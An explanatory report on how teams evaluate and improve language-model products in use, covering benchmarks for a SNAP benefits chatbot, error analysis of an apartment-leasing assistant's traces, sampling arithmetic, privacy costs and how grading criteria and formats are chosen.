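# Evaluating and improving language-model products in use: reviewing outputs, revising instructions and judging response quality

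## What is being evaluated when a language-model product is in use, and how do teams do it?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. Companies and public bodies use these models to build products such as chatbots that answer questions about government services, advice tools for farmers and assistants that write code. Most of them rent access to a model from a developer like Anthropic, Google or OpenAI rather than training their own, and add the instructions, documents and screens that turn it into a service. Evaluation means finding out whether the service does what its users need. Teams have to keep evaluating a live product because the users' questions, the facts behind the answers and the model itself keep changing.

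*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, distinguishes model-level from product-level evaluation, which often go by the same name. Model-level evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. Product-level evaluation covers the whole system, including its interface, in the setting where people use it.

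### The parts of a product

SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps), helps low-income households in the United States buy food. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a SNAP chatbot for Indiana. The model is told to act as a SNAP policy expert, ask the user clarifying questions, and use the state's policy manual, attached as a PDF, as its primary source. It must also include a disclaimer in any answer with serious consequences for the user.

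Those standing instructions are the system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user writes. The manual is a source document. If the documents are too long to give the model in full, a retrieval step selects the passages that seem relevant and passes only those to the model. Many products also give the model tools, such as web search or a benefits calculator. The interface is what the user sees and uses, including how much of a reply fits on a phone screen. A trace is the full record of one interaction, including the user's messages, the instructions and documents the model received, its tool calls and its replies.

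### Why a good model can give a bad answer

In August and September 2025, Propel, a company that builds software for people on benefits, asked 44 models, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" According to Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, federal rules cap savings at $3,000, or $4,500 for elderly or disabled people, but 37 states and the District of Columbia had dropped the cap for most applicants. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, replied that these savings "may make you ineligible", which could have discouraged many eligible people from applying. The best models of 2025 answered that it depended on the state and listed the 13 that still had a limit.

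Suppose someone asks the Indiana chatbot the question. Indiana was one of the 13, so a reply that most states ignore savings would be true and would do well on a general test, but it would mislead this user. Errors can also come from parts of the product other than the model. Retrieval may pick a passage about the federal cap, the manual may predate a rule change, or the screen may cut off the sentence that begins "but in Indiana". Conversely, a mediocre model given the right page may answer well.

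Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored 91.50% on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 70.43% on SNAP questions, according to the testing company Vals AI (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The comparison is suggestive at best because the two tests use different scales and another model answered whenever Fable 5 refused a question.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) provides better evidence by holding the model fixed and varying whether it can search the web or ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.6% with a single reply and no tools, 40.6% with search, 60.9% with follow-up questions, and 68.1% with both. The ranking also changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash led with neither, at 37.9%, while MiniMax-M3 scored 26.9%; with both, MiniMax-M3 scored 64.1% and Gemini 59.5%. A newer model does not guarantee a better product either. On the October 2026 leaderboard,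 GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, about ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

A benchmark closer to the product's subject helps, up to a point. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers about British government services, which a model generated from gov.uk pages. The models tested seldom declined to answer, which is worrying when the questions are about government services. But the questions are synthetic, the tests cover models rather than any particular chatbot, and the authors warn that the expected answers will go out of date as policy changes.

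When a caseworker uses a chatbot to answer a client's question, the client gets the caseworker's answer, which may be wrong even if the chatbot's is right, so the chatbot's accuracy and its users' accuracy are separate quantities. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles a test of 45 difficult SNAP questions. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Those who saw suggestions that were 96–100% correct got only about 76% right, because they did not always follow good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got 65% right, compared with 22% for those without suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on questions that caseworkers otherwise found easy. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance instead of running a live chatbot, and the questions were multiple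 choice, so the exact effects may not carry over to real use.

### The cycle

Teams work in a cycle of sampling outputs, reviewing them, naming the failures, making a change, testing again, releasing the change and monitoring the results. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, reduces the core of this cycle to four phases (define, test, diagnose, fix) and argues that teams should repeat them whenever they change the prompt or model.

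For the Indiana chatbot, one round of evaluation and revision might start with the team drawing 100 traces from the past week. Reviewers, at least one of whom knows SNAP policy, read the traces and note what went wrong in each. They then group the notes into types of failure and count each type, a practice known as error analysis. The resulting list of types, with definitions, is a failure taxonomy. Suppose 14 replies quote the federal savings cap, and in 11 of those the trace shows that retrieval had supplied a federal page. The team removes the page and runs the new version on its reference set, a fixed collection of test questions with expert-approved answers. It checks the answers to every question, including those unrelated to savings, because the chatbot may have relied on the same page for correct answers on other topics. A case that was acceptable before the change and is worse after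 it is a regression.

If the test results are good, the team releases the new version, often to a small group first. It may run an A/B test, giving the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Then it monitors complaints, ratings and new traces. Commey uses "offline evaluation" for the tests before release, which catch failures the team already knows about, and "online evaluation" for the monitoring afterwards, which finds failures nobody anticipated.

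Programmers have tested software in loops for decades, but Commey argues that a language model breaks the assumptions behind ordinary tests. The same input can produce different outputs. A right answer can be worded in many ways, so a test cannot simply compare strings. The provider may update the model without notice, and usually nobody has written down what a good response is.

### Quality, measurement and threshold

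Writing it down takes three decisions, which van der Maden and colleagues are careful to keep apart. One is the quality of interest: what the team cares about, say that people get sound guidance on eligibility. Another is the measurement, the way the team observes that quality, whether by expert ratings, automated checks or users' behavior. The last is the threshold, the level that counts as acceptable. (The paper's terms are construct, measurement and criterion, though in most evaluation work a criterion is one stated requirement that a response passes or fails.)

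Any measurable definition of quality leaves something out. Commey suggests that "helpful" might be defined as replying within five seconds, with actionable next steps and no jargon, and "accurate" as having support in the retrieved documents for every factual claim. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 3* adds that replies should use language someone at a sixth-grade reading level can follow, and offer the user choices where straightforward advice would be inappropriate. These checks are sensible, but a reply could meet the ones for speed, simple language and next steps and still tell an eligible person not to apply.

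The SNAP benchmark shows how easily the three are confused. In its first version, from June 2026, Vals AI wrote 459 questions with about seven expert-validated criteria each, and scored each model by the share of criteria it met. A score of 71.7% therefore means that a model met 71.7% of the criteria, not that 71.7% of its answers were right. An answer that meets five of seven criteria can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which two it missed. Vals AI nonetheless interpreted the score as wrong answers nearly 30% of the time. The scores also contain measurement error, since a model did the grading and agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6% of the 124 criteria used to check it. The findings also changed between versions. Letting models ask follow-up questions raised scores by an average of about 7.6 points in the first version and about 24.5 in the revised version, which tested largely the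 same models.

The threshold looks even less reliable. In June, Vals AI wrote that every model fell short because none crossed 75%. The revised text sets the threshold at 70%. Both thresholds are just above the best score in the results they describe, which suggests that Vals AI chose them after seeing the data. A team deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to set its threshold before seeing the results, based on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who gets it.

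### What teams do in practice

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how teams evaluate these products, based on work at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 26 people there who were building language-model features, then emailed a survey to 12,878 practitioners. They got 332 responses, a rate of under 3%, and only 182 of those covered language-model work. One interviewee said the hardest thing had been answering the question "What is a bug?" Another described engineers who expected every test to pass, as in ordinary software, when 63 failures on a benchmark might just show the system's limits.

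Most respondents (76.6%) reported evaluating manually, about half had used a model as a grader, and 29.6% had automated tests running on a schedule. Just over a third (36.3%) agreed that teams lacked proper evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, saying that 76.6% of effort goes to manual testing and that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation. The first step of the cycle is reading customers' conversations, but privacy rules often kept developers from reading them at all, and a few teams had a model read them and report a quality score.

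The paper lists 19 "emerging solutions", from custom metrics to staged releases. Almost no one who had tried one called it useless, but these are self-reports from volunteers at one rich company, and the paper states that it did not test whether the solutions work.

Later surveys of other companies had similar findings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 75% of its case-study teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task.

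Van der Maden and colleagues went looking for the detail behind such figures. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners, from startups to Fortune 500 firms, in fields including health care, law, education and cars. Almost all built on models that someone else had trained. The interviews yielded ten activities:

| Activity | What it involves | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
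| Informal checks | Trying prompts and judging the replies by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Ratings, interviews, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Repeated review by lawyers, designers and other specialists | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard metrics, leaderboards, model graders | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning vague reactions into things to check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking the few numbers a team can explain or act on | 14 |
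| Building a toolkit | Making one-off tests reusable | 11 |
| Alignment | Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documentation | Recording methods and decisions | 6 |
| Advocacy | Winning time and money for evaluation | 10 |

Informal checks, which practitioners call "vibe checks", vary more than the name suggests. One interviewee, who was building a creative-writing assistant, ran the same prompt for many characters, read the lines aloud and scored each out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Another developed a list of quality markers by examining their own likes and dislikes. Ordinary users also run informal checks when choosing between models. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes people testing models on tasks from their own work and judging the replies by personal standards. This catches things that benchmarks miss, but it also means that no two people run the same test.

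Automated tests disappointed many of those who tried them. One engineer called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product at hand. Only three interviewees were actively using model graders, though that figure is from early 2025 and is probably out of date. User feedback was the most common activity, but a team cannot tell from a thumbs-down what was wrong with a legal answer. Teams learned more by watching people use the product. A researcher on an in-car voice assistant described sessions in which users thought aloud while the system did something only roughly related to their request. The technical staff would call this a bug and would have fixed it, but the user would be delighted and say, "It just did what I wanted."

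### The results-actionability gap

The study identifies five challenges, four of which earlier research had also found. Ten of the 19 interviewees had trouble agreeing with colleagues on the aim of evaluation, 13 struggled to define what "good" meant, 13 could not settle on a method, and 10 ran into technical or staffing barriers. The fifth challenge, which affected 17 interviewees, is the "results-actionability gap", in which teams collect findings but cannot turn them into improvements.

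Evaluation can reveal a problem without showing the team what to change. Some findings are credible but too general to act on. A team testing a training-support chatbot heard from a young Black woman that it seemed patronizing, which had not occurred to them. They believed her, but it was unclear whether to change the tone in the system prompt, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Other findings are precise but don't identify the cause. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 on "groundedness", meaning how far answers rest on the supplied documents. The best answer was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether bad scores would make them withdraw the product. They had a quality and a measurement but no threshold. Another interviewee, who could adjust the prompt, model, retrieval and settings,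 asked, "Which dials do I change?" Sometimes the team knew about a problem and released the product anyway.

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three remedies. First, teams should plan evaluation while designing the product. For each component, they should write down the most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could adjust. Second, they should keep a shared log of observations, meet briefly each week to make sense of it, and ask experts to explain why an output fails instead of just marking it wrong. Third, they should change one thing at a time and record the date, the effect and whether they kept the change.

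This advice is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on what interviewees said had worked for them, plus examples from related work. One team reported saving weeks by keeping its evaluation records, but nobody compared teams that followed the advice with teams that did not. Changing one thing at a time can also miss faults that arise from a combination of parts, a known weakness that one interviewee complained about. If a feature works "two times in five", as another put it, a single rerun after a change shows very little. Reading traces helps with some of these problems. A reviewer cannot tell from a score of 0.5 whether the search or the answer was bad, but a trace contains the retrieved passages, so the reviewer can see whether the right one was there.

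### Is judging by feel a failure of method?

Several interviewees seemed embarrassed by their informal checks, and one called the team's approach "not at all scientific", but Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary adaptation to how language models behave. They think researchers should help teams make the checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. Their reasons are that general-purpose models are used in specific settings that no benchmark anticipated, that outputs vary and often have no single right answer, that familiar metrics don't reflect users' experience, and that new evaluation tools seem to take more effort to learn than they save. They also point out that study after study has found heavy reliance on human judgment, including studies that predate the current generation of models.

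The first two reasons are persuasive. Someone has to look at the outputs before anyone can know what to measure, and the in-car assistant shows how wrong a specification written in advance can be. The argument from persistence is weaker, because people also keep doing what is quick and easy, and new tools may become easier to learn. The paper is therefore right to claim only that these practices "may be" necessary.

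Nineteen interviews can show that a practice exists and what it is like, but not how common it is, so 12 of 19 is not an estimate of the share of all teams that rely on informal checks. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and industry events, which probably favored people who already cared about evaluation. They relied on what people said they did and did not observe their work. They acknowledge that their background in human-computer interaction inclines them toward social and organizational explanations. They also did not measure whether any of the products were good, so it is unknown whether the teams that trusted their instincts were right to do so.

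## How do reviewers turn conversations into a list of failures?

People who read a product's traces without a method tend to remember the worst examples and lose track of how often each problem came up. Error analysis guards against both by having reviewers take notes and count problems. Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, and Shreya Shankar, a researcher who builds document-processing tools with language models, have taught it to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. On Lenny's Podcast (*Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, 2025), Husain showed an eight-year-old lecture in which the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng was already teaching the technique for older systems. Husain and Shankar's evidence that it works comes from consulting and teaching, not experiments, and they sell a course on it, so their claims about its value deserve more caution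 than the procedure does.

### The procedure

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend starting with about 100 varied traces. Someone who knows the subject reads them and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong in each. The reviewer then groups and counts the notes, and keeps reading until new traces stop adding failure types or changing the existing ones. Husain and Shankar usually prefer to have one trusted expert do this, because a committee makes it slow and expensive.

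The notes can be informal, but they have to be specific. On the podcast, Husain called an abrupt phone transfer "jank", then wrote down "Did not confirm call transfer with user". Someone sorting the notes a week later wouldn't know what "jank" referred to.

Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading the conversations in *AI Evals*, a long set of answers to students' questions. Reviewers with a checklist overlook whatever it leaves out, and their standards shift as they read anyway. They should instead note anything that makes the product less useful, including faults outside the model. If a support chatbot tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should note the missing link even if the chatbot has no way to fetch one. Reviewers look for causes only after the team has decided which problems to fix.

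In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain estimates that a reviewer who knows the system prompt needs about 30 seconds per trace, or less than an hour for 100 traces. That may be realistic for questions about apartments, but a reviewer who has to check each answer against a state's benefits manual will need far longer.

### Where the terms come from

Husain and Shankar call the note-taking "open coding", the grouping "axial coding" and the stopping point "theoretical saturation". These terms come from grounded theory, a method for building explanations from interviews and field notes instead of testing a theory chosen beforehand. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set it out in 1967. In open coding, a researcher labels the material without starting from a fixed list. Axial coding, which Strauss and Juliet Corbin described later, relates the categories to one another,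 for example by asking under what conditions something happens and what follows from it. The researcher reaches saturation when further material adds nothing to the categories.

Product teams use the terms more loosely. An axial code in error analysis is just a failure type, and nobody has to explain how the types relate. Product teams also want to know how common a failure is, so they can't choose their traces quite as freely as grounded theorists choose interviews. Grounded theorists deliberately pick their next interviews to fill gaps in the emerging theory, and don't expect the result to show how common anything is.

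### From notes to counts at Nurture Boss

Nurture Boss sells apartment managers an assistant that answers current and prospective tenants by text message, phone and web chat. The assistant can also look up vacancies and book tours. Husain worked with the company and has publicly reviewed some of its anonymized traces, on the podcast and in the interview. Six of those conversations went wrong as follows.

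| What happened | Husain's note, in substance | Failure type |
|---|---|---|
| A user wanted a one-bedroom with a bathroom that did not connect to the bedroom. The assistant listed three apartments regardless. | Did not follow the user's instructions | Ignored requirement |
| A user asked to hear when a one-bedroom with a study became available. The assistant replied that it had no information. | Should have handed off to a human | Human handoff |
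| A user moving from California to Texas accepted a virtual tour. The property gives only in-person tours. | We don't do virtual tours | Nonexistent service |
| Another user asked about virtual tours, and the assistant confirmed that they were available. | Offered virtual tour | Nonexistent service |
| A user texted in short fragments, and the assistant could not follow. | Conversation flow is janky because of text messages | Conversation flow |
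| A resident was asking about first-floor apartments and a repair when the assistant transferred the call without warning. | Did not confirm call transfer with user | Human handoff |

To group the notes, Husain exported them all to a spreadsheet and gave them to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The prompt, published by Lenny's Podcast, asked for five or six categories. One suggestion, "capability limitations", was too vague to show what needed fixing. Shankar's test is whether another person could label traces with the category, which they could do with "date formatting error" but not with "temporal issues".

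Husain's edited list had five types: tour scheduling and rescheduling, human handoff, output formatting, conversation flow, and promises to follow up that the assistant did not keep. A second model, running inside the spreadsheet, assigned each note to a type, and Husain went back and forth, rewording notes and types that did not fit. Shankar adds a "none of the above" option so that the model does not force a note into the wrong type. The bathroom request would end up there. The virtual tours could go under scheduling, but the fault was offering something the property does not have, and the remedy would be different. With two types added for these, the six conversations give this count:

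| Failure type | Count |
|---|---|
| Human handoff | 2 |
| Nonexistent service | 2 |
| Conversation flow | 1 |
| Ignored requirement | 1 |

The six conversations were chosen for a demonstration, so they don't show how common each failure is. Husain's full spreadsheet had about 40 notes from roughly 100 traces, and 17 of those notes were about conversation flow, which accounts for only one of the six conversations. Husain (2025) reports in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* that conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling together made up over 60% of all problems.

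A team may decide to fix failed handoffs before awkward replies, even if awkward replies are more common, because a failed handoff does more damage. Other problems are so easy to fix that their rank doesn't matter. For example, some of the assistant's text messages contained markdown, the asterisks and brackets that a web page turns into bold type and links but a phone shows unchanged. One line in the system prompt might stop this, and a few lines of ordinary code can check for it.

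Nurture Boss's most impressive result was in handling dates. Its assistant failed 66% of the time when users said things like "two weeks from now", so the team sorted these failures, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. The 66% covers only conversations in which someone gave such a date, so even a failure rate this high can mean few failures across all traces. Husain doesn't say how many conversations the percentages are based on. Also, a team that keeps revising a product against a set of tests will usually do better on those tests than on new conversations.

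### Why record the first failure

Later errors often follow from earlier ones. The assistant offered the user from California a virtual tour, although the system could book only in-person tours. The assistant then booked an in-person tour and described it as virtual. Without the false offer, it would not have given the false confirmation. A reviewer who counts both errors records one fault twice, and the team may spend time on the confirmation instead of the offer that caused it.

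The rule can miss later failures that are independent of the first. In the same conversation, the user asked to move the tour to the next day, and the assistant made a second booking and left the first in place because it had no way to reschedule. That would have happened with an in-person tour too. Husain wrote down both problems, but a reviewer who stopped at the first would have missed the double booking. Counts made under the rule include only first failures, so they understate failures that tend to come late in a conversation. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure and start tagging independent ones as they gain experience. Rereading after a fix also helps, because failures that used to come second then come first.

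It isn't always obvious which failure came first. In the phone-transfer conversation, the user had already asked about the first floor once and got an answer about one-bedrooms in general. That was arguably the first failure, and the transfer was the second.

For products that work in several steps, the first failure can also show where to look. The team counts failures in a grid, with the last step that worked in the rows and the first step that failed in the columns. In one example from *AI Evals*, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, and 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

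### What 100 traces can and cannot reveal

Suppose a failure affects a share *p* of all conversations. A randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True frequency | Chance of seeing it in 30 traces | In 100 traces | In 1,000 traces |
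|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |

Reviewing a hundred traces will reveal most of the common problems but will probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand conversations. In a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a week, that problem would affect ten people a week. That may be tolerable for stray asterisks but not for a bad reply to someone in a mental-health emergency.

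Finding no examples of a failure in a sample doesn't show that it never happens. If a failure occurred in 3% of traces, a reviewer would still have about a 5% chance of reading 100 traces without seeing it (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding none in 100 traces therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a sample of *n* traces, this limit is approximately 3/*n*.

Saturation is a reasonable point at which to stop reading and start fixing, but it doesn't mean the list is complete. Husain admitted on the podcast that 100 traces is not a magic number and that they chose it partly so that people would not be intimidated. Shankar said some people find they need only 60, 40 or even 15. But if the last 30 random traces have shown nothing new, the undiscovered types together could still affect up to 10% of conversations.

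The counts are imprecise too. If the 17 conversation-flow problems came from a random sample of 100, the true rate could be from about 11% to 26%. The sample shows that the problem is common, but it is too small to detect a modest improvement a month later.

### Choosing which traces to read

This arithmetic assumes random sampling, in which every trace has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all conversations. The drawback is that most traces in a small random sample will be routine.

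In stratified sampling, the team divides the traces into groups, such as text messages and phone calls, and samples randomly within each. This ensures that the sample includes enough traces from the smaller groups, and the team can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group by its real size. Suppose an assistant handles 9,000 text conversations and 1,000 phone calls a month, and a reviewer reads 50 of each. Five of the text conversations (10%) and 20 of the calls (40%) fail. The failure rate in the sample is 25%, but the estimate for the whole product is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%.

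Targeted sampling means looking where failures are likely, such as in complaints, repeated attempts and unusually long conversations. It is the only practical way to collect examples of a rare failure, but it cannot provide an overall failure rate. If 30 of 50 conversations with a thumbs-down contain a failure, that 60% rate applies only to conversations with a thumbs-down. Targeted sampling will also miss problems that users don't notice, such as the virtual tour that a user happily accepts.

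Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing a varied pool of traces, which an agent can choose by grouping similar traces and picking from each group. They also recommend counting failures to see which is most common. But a varied pool overrepresents unusual conversations, so its most common failure may not be the most common one in use. They also suggest including some random traces in every batch to catch problems that other signals would miss. Counting failures separately in these random traces gives an unbiased but very rough estimate of how often they occur in use. Four failures in 20 random traces would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 42%.

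A new product has no conversations to sample, so the team has to invent requests. Husain and Shankar suggest listing the ways requests differ, such as diet, cuisine and complexity for a recipe app, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A model then produces more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each into a question. This avoids the repetitive questions a model gives when simply asked for test questions. The team runs the questions through the product to get real traces, which can reveal failures but not how often real users would meet them.

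### What software can take over

Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) describes a "skill" that Shankar presented in June 2026. A skill is a set of written instructions for a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs. Following ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026), the agent studies the traces, builds a review page suited to them and selects a varied first batch. While the reviewer writes notes, the agent updates the failure taxonomy, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next traces for the reviewer to read. Choosing examples based on what a person has already labeled is called active learning. For example, after a note about a virtual tour, the agent can look for other conversations that mention one, and the reviewer accepts or rejects what it finds.

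The instructions restrict the tool to interactive sessions. Husain and Shankar want the reviewer to annotate at least 30 traces before seeing any suggestions. Their main reasons are that a model lacks the product knowledge to recognize many failures and that early suggestions can bias the reviewer.

The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Shankar said on the podcast that ChatGPT would certainly have approved the conversation with the nonexistent virtual tour, but they didn't test this. In *How to Master AI Evals* they gave ChatGPT the bathroom conversation, and it flagged that the assistant had ignored the request but missed the markdown in a text message. Both problems come from missing context, and a team could supply much of it, for instance with a list of the services each property offers. Models have also improved since those recordings. Husain and Shankar have changed their position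 too. In 2025 Shankar said note-taking "is not the place for an LLM", but they now let an agent propose failures after the first 30.

Some judgments can't be supplied in advance because nobody has made them yet. When the assistant told the user that it had no information about apartments with a study, the reply was accurate and polite. Husain marked it as a failure because the product exists to win tenants, and this prospective tenant got no further help. The trace alone can't settle whether that counts as a failure, so someone at the company has to decide, and often they realize there is a decision to make only after reading a conversation like this one. The worry about bias is also plausible, though they offer no experiment to support it.

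Models can also group failures badly. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar warn that a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other is about speed. An agent that searches for failures already on the list will mostly find more examples of those failures.

Other tools automate more of the work. Arize, which sells monitoring software, offers both a manual process and tools that produce failure categories directly from traces. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* argues for automating every step, including writing the notes, but the company still thinks people need to inspect traces.

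### The privacy cost

Error analysis requires staff to read what users wrote, which the users may not expect. People tell a benefits chatbot about their income, illnesses and family troubles. Targeted sampling is more intrusive because a search for badly handled emergencies turns up the most private conversations. Uploading notes or traces to an outside model for grouping also sends any personal details in them to another company.

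Husain and Shankar think nothing replaces real interactions, so *AI Evals* ranks the options by how close each is to real ones. The best option is to find real conversations that the team is allowed to read, either from a customer who agrees to share some or from test users. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not hold for everyone.

If the team can't read the data, experts who already have access to it may be able to review it as part of their normal work. For example, an AI medical research assistant could show a clinician the evidence for each claim. The clinician's corrections would become evaluation data, subject to the same limits on storage and sharing as the original data.

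Reviewers can also remove or change personal details. If the details are too sensitive to keep, this has to happen before the trace is stored. Redaction software misses some details, so someone has to check its output. It can also remove evidence of a failure. If it had blanked out every date in the conversation with the user from California, a reviewer might not have noticed the double booking. Invented conversations protect users best, but they are the last resort because they show little about how real people behave.

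### Can a skilled team skip formal evaluation?

Some successful teams appear to do none of this. Lenny Rachitsky, the podcast's host, recalled that a leader of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had said they did no formal evaluation and just used the product and judged it by feel. Claude Code was widely admired at the time, so many people concluded that evaluation was unnecessary.

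Husain and Shankar reply that Claude Code is a special case. Anthropic had already tested the underlying models on many coding benchmarks. Claude Code's developers also used it all day and had the expertise to tell immediately whether its code was good. Doctors, by contrast, don't spend their days using a chatbot that gives bad medical advice just to help its developer improve it. Husain adds that many teams that say they use their own product don't use it intensively enough to learn much.

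These are good reasons not to generalize from coding tools. Shankar also argues that the Claude Code team was probably doing error analysis without calling it that. This argument is weaker, because she acknowledged that she did not know what the team did. She also counts use by staff, monitoring and A/B tests as evaluation, a definition so broad that almost any team would meet it. The useful question is whether written notes, counts and repeatable tests add anything to what skilled users notice on their own.

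Anthropic has since given its own account in an engineering post of January 2026. Claude Code did start with fast iteration on feedback from employees and outside users. The team added formal evaluations later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits. According to the post, relying on feedback alone often stops working when users report that a product feels worse after a change and the team can only guess whether they are right. So the skeptics were right about the early stage, at least for this product, but Anthropic came to think that feedback alone was not enough once a product had grown.

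According to the podcast's summary, the work takes 30 minutes a week after the initial setup, but Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects. A small team could reasonably hesitate to commit that much time.

Nurture Boss's experience partly supports both sides. Its staff had been using the assistant, with help from a few early customers, and reading the traces still turned up enough problems to keep them busy with fixes for several weeks. But with so much to fix, Jacob Carter, the founder, saw no need to build automated tests until later.

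## How are the criteria for a good response written, and why do they change?

A failure taxonomy lists what has gone wrong so far. To grade the next batch of replies, reviewers also need to know what a reply has to do. "Be helpful" is too vague, because one reviewer may want a quick answer and another a complete one. Teams therefore split that aim into criteria that a reply can pass or fail. A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for applying them.

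### Splitting "helpful" into criteria

Suppose a user asks the Indiana SNAP chatbot whether having $10,000 in savings disqualifies them. The team might start with four criteria, each with an invented example of an answer that passes and one that fails.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the savings limit that applies to the user | "Indiana has a savings limit of $3,000." | "Most states no longer count savings." |
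| Names a next step the user can take | "You can apply online or at your county office." | "Please contact the relevant authority." |
| Leaves the decision to the state | "The state makes the final decision, and anyone can apply." | "You don't qualify, so don't apply." |
| Does not comment on how the user lives | "Savings above the limit count against an application." | "With that much in the bank, you should be fine." |

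The last criterion is part of what the team means by "appropriate tone". Reviewers will argue about tone, but they can easily spot a remark about how someone handles money.

Then a reviewer reaches a trace in which a user mentions that her husband is 67 and later asks about savings. The chatbot gives the $3,000 limit, so the reply seems to pass, but the limit for a household with an elderly member is $4,500. The team rewrites the first criterion: "Gives the savings limit for the user's household, or both limits if the conversation doesn't show which applies." The reply now fails, as do the passing example in the table and any similar replies that reviewers passed last week.

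Some qualities are hard to capture in a rule that is easy to check. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, found that finance professionals liked brief answers, but what they considered brief depended on the question, so a word limit would often be wrong.

### What each grading format records and loses

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
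|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Whether a reply meets a requirement | How narrowly it passed or failed |
| Numerical scale | A reviewer's estimate of degree | A shared meaning for each number |
| Side-by-side comparison | Which of two replies is better | Whether either is good enough, and why |
| Written critique | Reasons and suggested changes | Counts, until someone sorts the comments |

Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail judgments to numeric scales. They argue in *AI Evals* that reviewers using scales disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and need larger samples to detect a change. For partial success, they recommend splitting the requirement into separate checks, so that a reply with four of five expected facts gets four passes and one fail. Some research supports their preference. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic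 Conversational Contexts* (2026), people mostly treated the reasonableness of a reply as a yes-or-no matter. In tests of model graders for *WebDevJudge* (2025), binary checks worked better than a multi-point scale when the models graded one answer at a time.

Scores on a scale can be reliable if they are averaged across enough people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 is perfect) on all three scales. But averaging hides how much individuals differ, and few product teams have 12 reviewers. The choice of scale had more effect on how closely model graders matched the students. Agreement was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The researchers call 0–10 consistently the weakest, although it did best on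 one of their six benchmarks. They didn't test pass/fail, so their results don't show whether Husain and Shankar are right.

Graders can detect differences when comparing replies side by side that they miss when scoring each reply separately. *PersEvalBench* (2026) had five model graders judge 403 pairs of replies, where only one reply in each pair used the user's history appropriately. When comparing the two side by side, the graders chose the right reply 89% of the time. When they scored each reply from 1 to 5, the right one scored higher in only 63% of pairs and tied in 36%, so it almost never scored lower. Neither format showed whether a bad reply had used too much of the history or too little, which a team would need to know to fix the problem.

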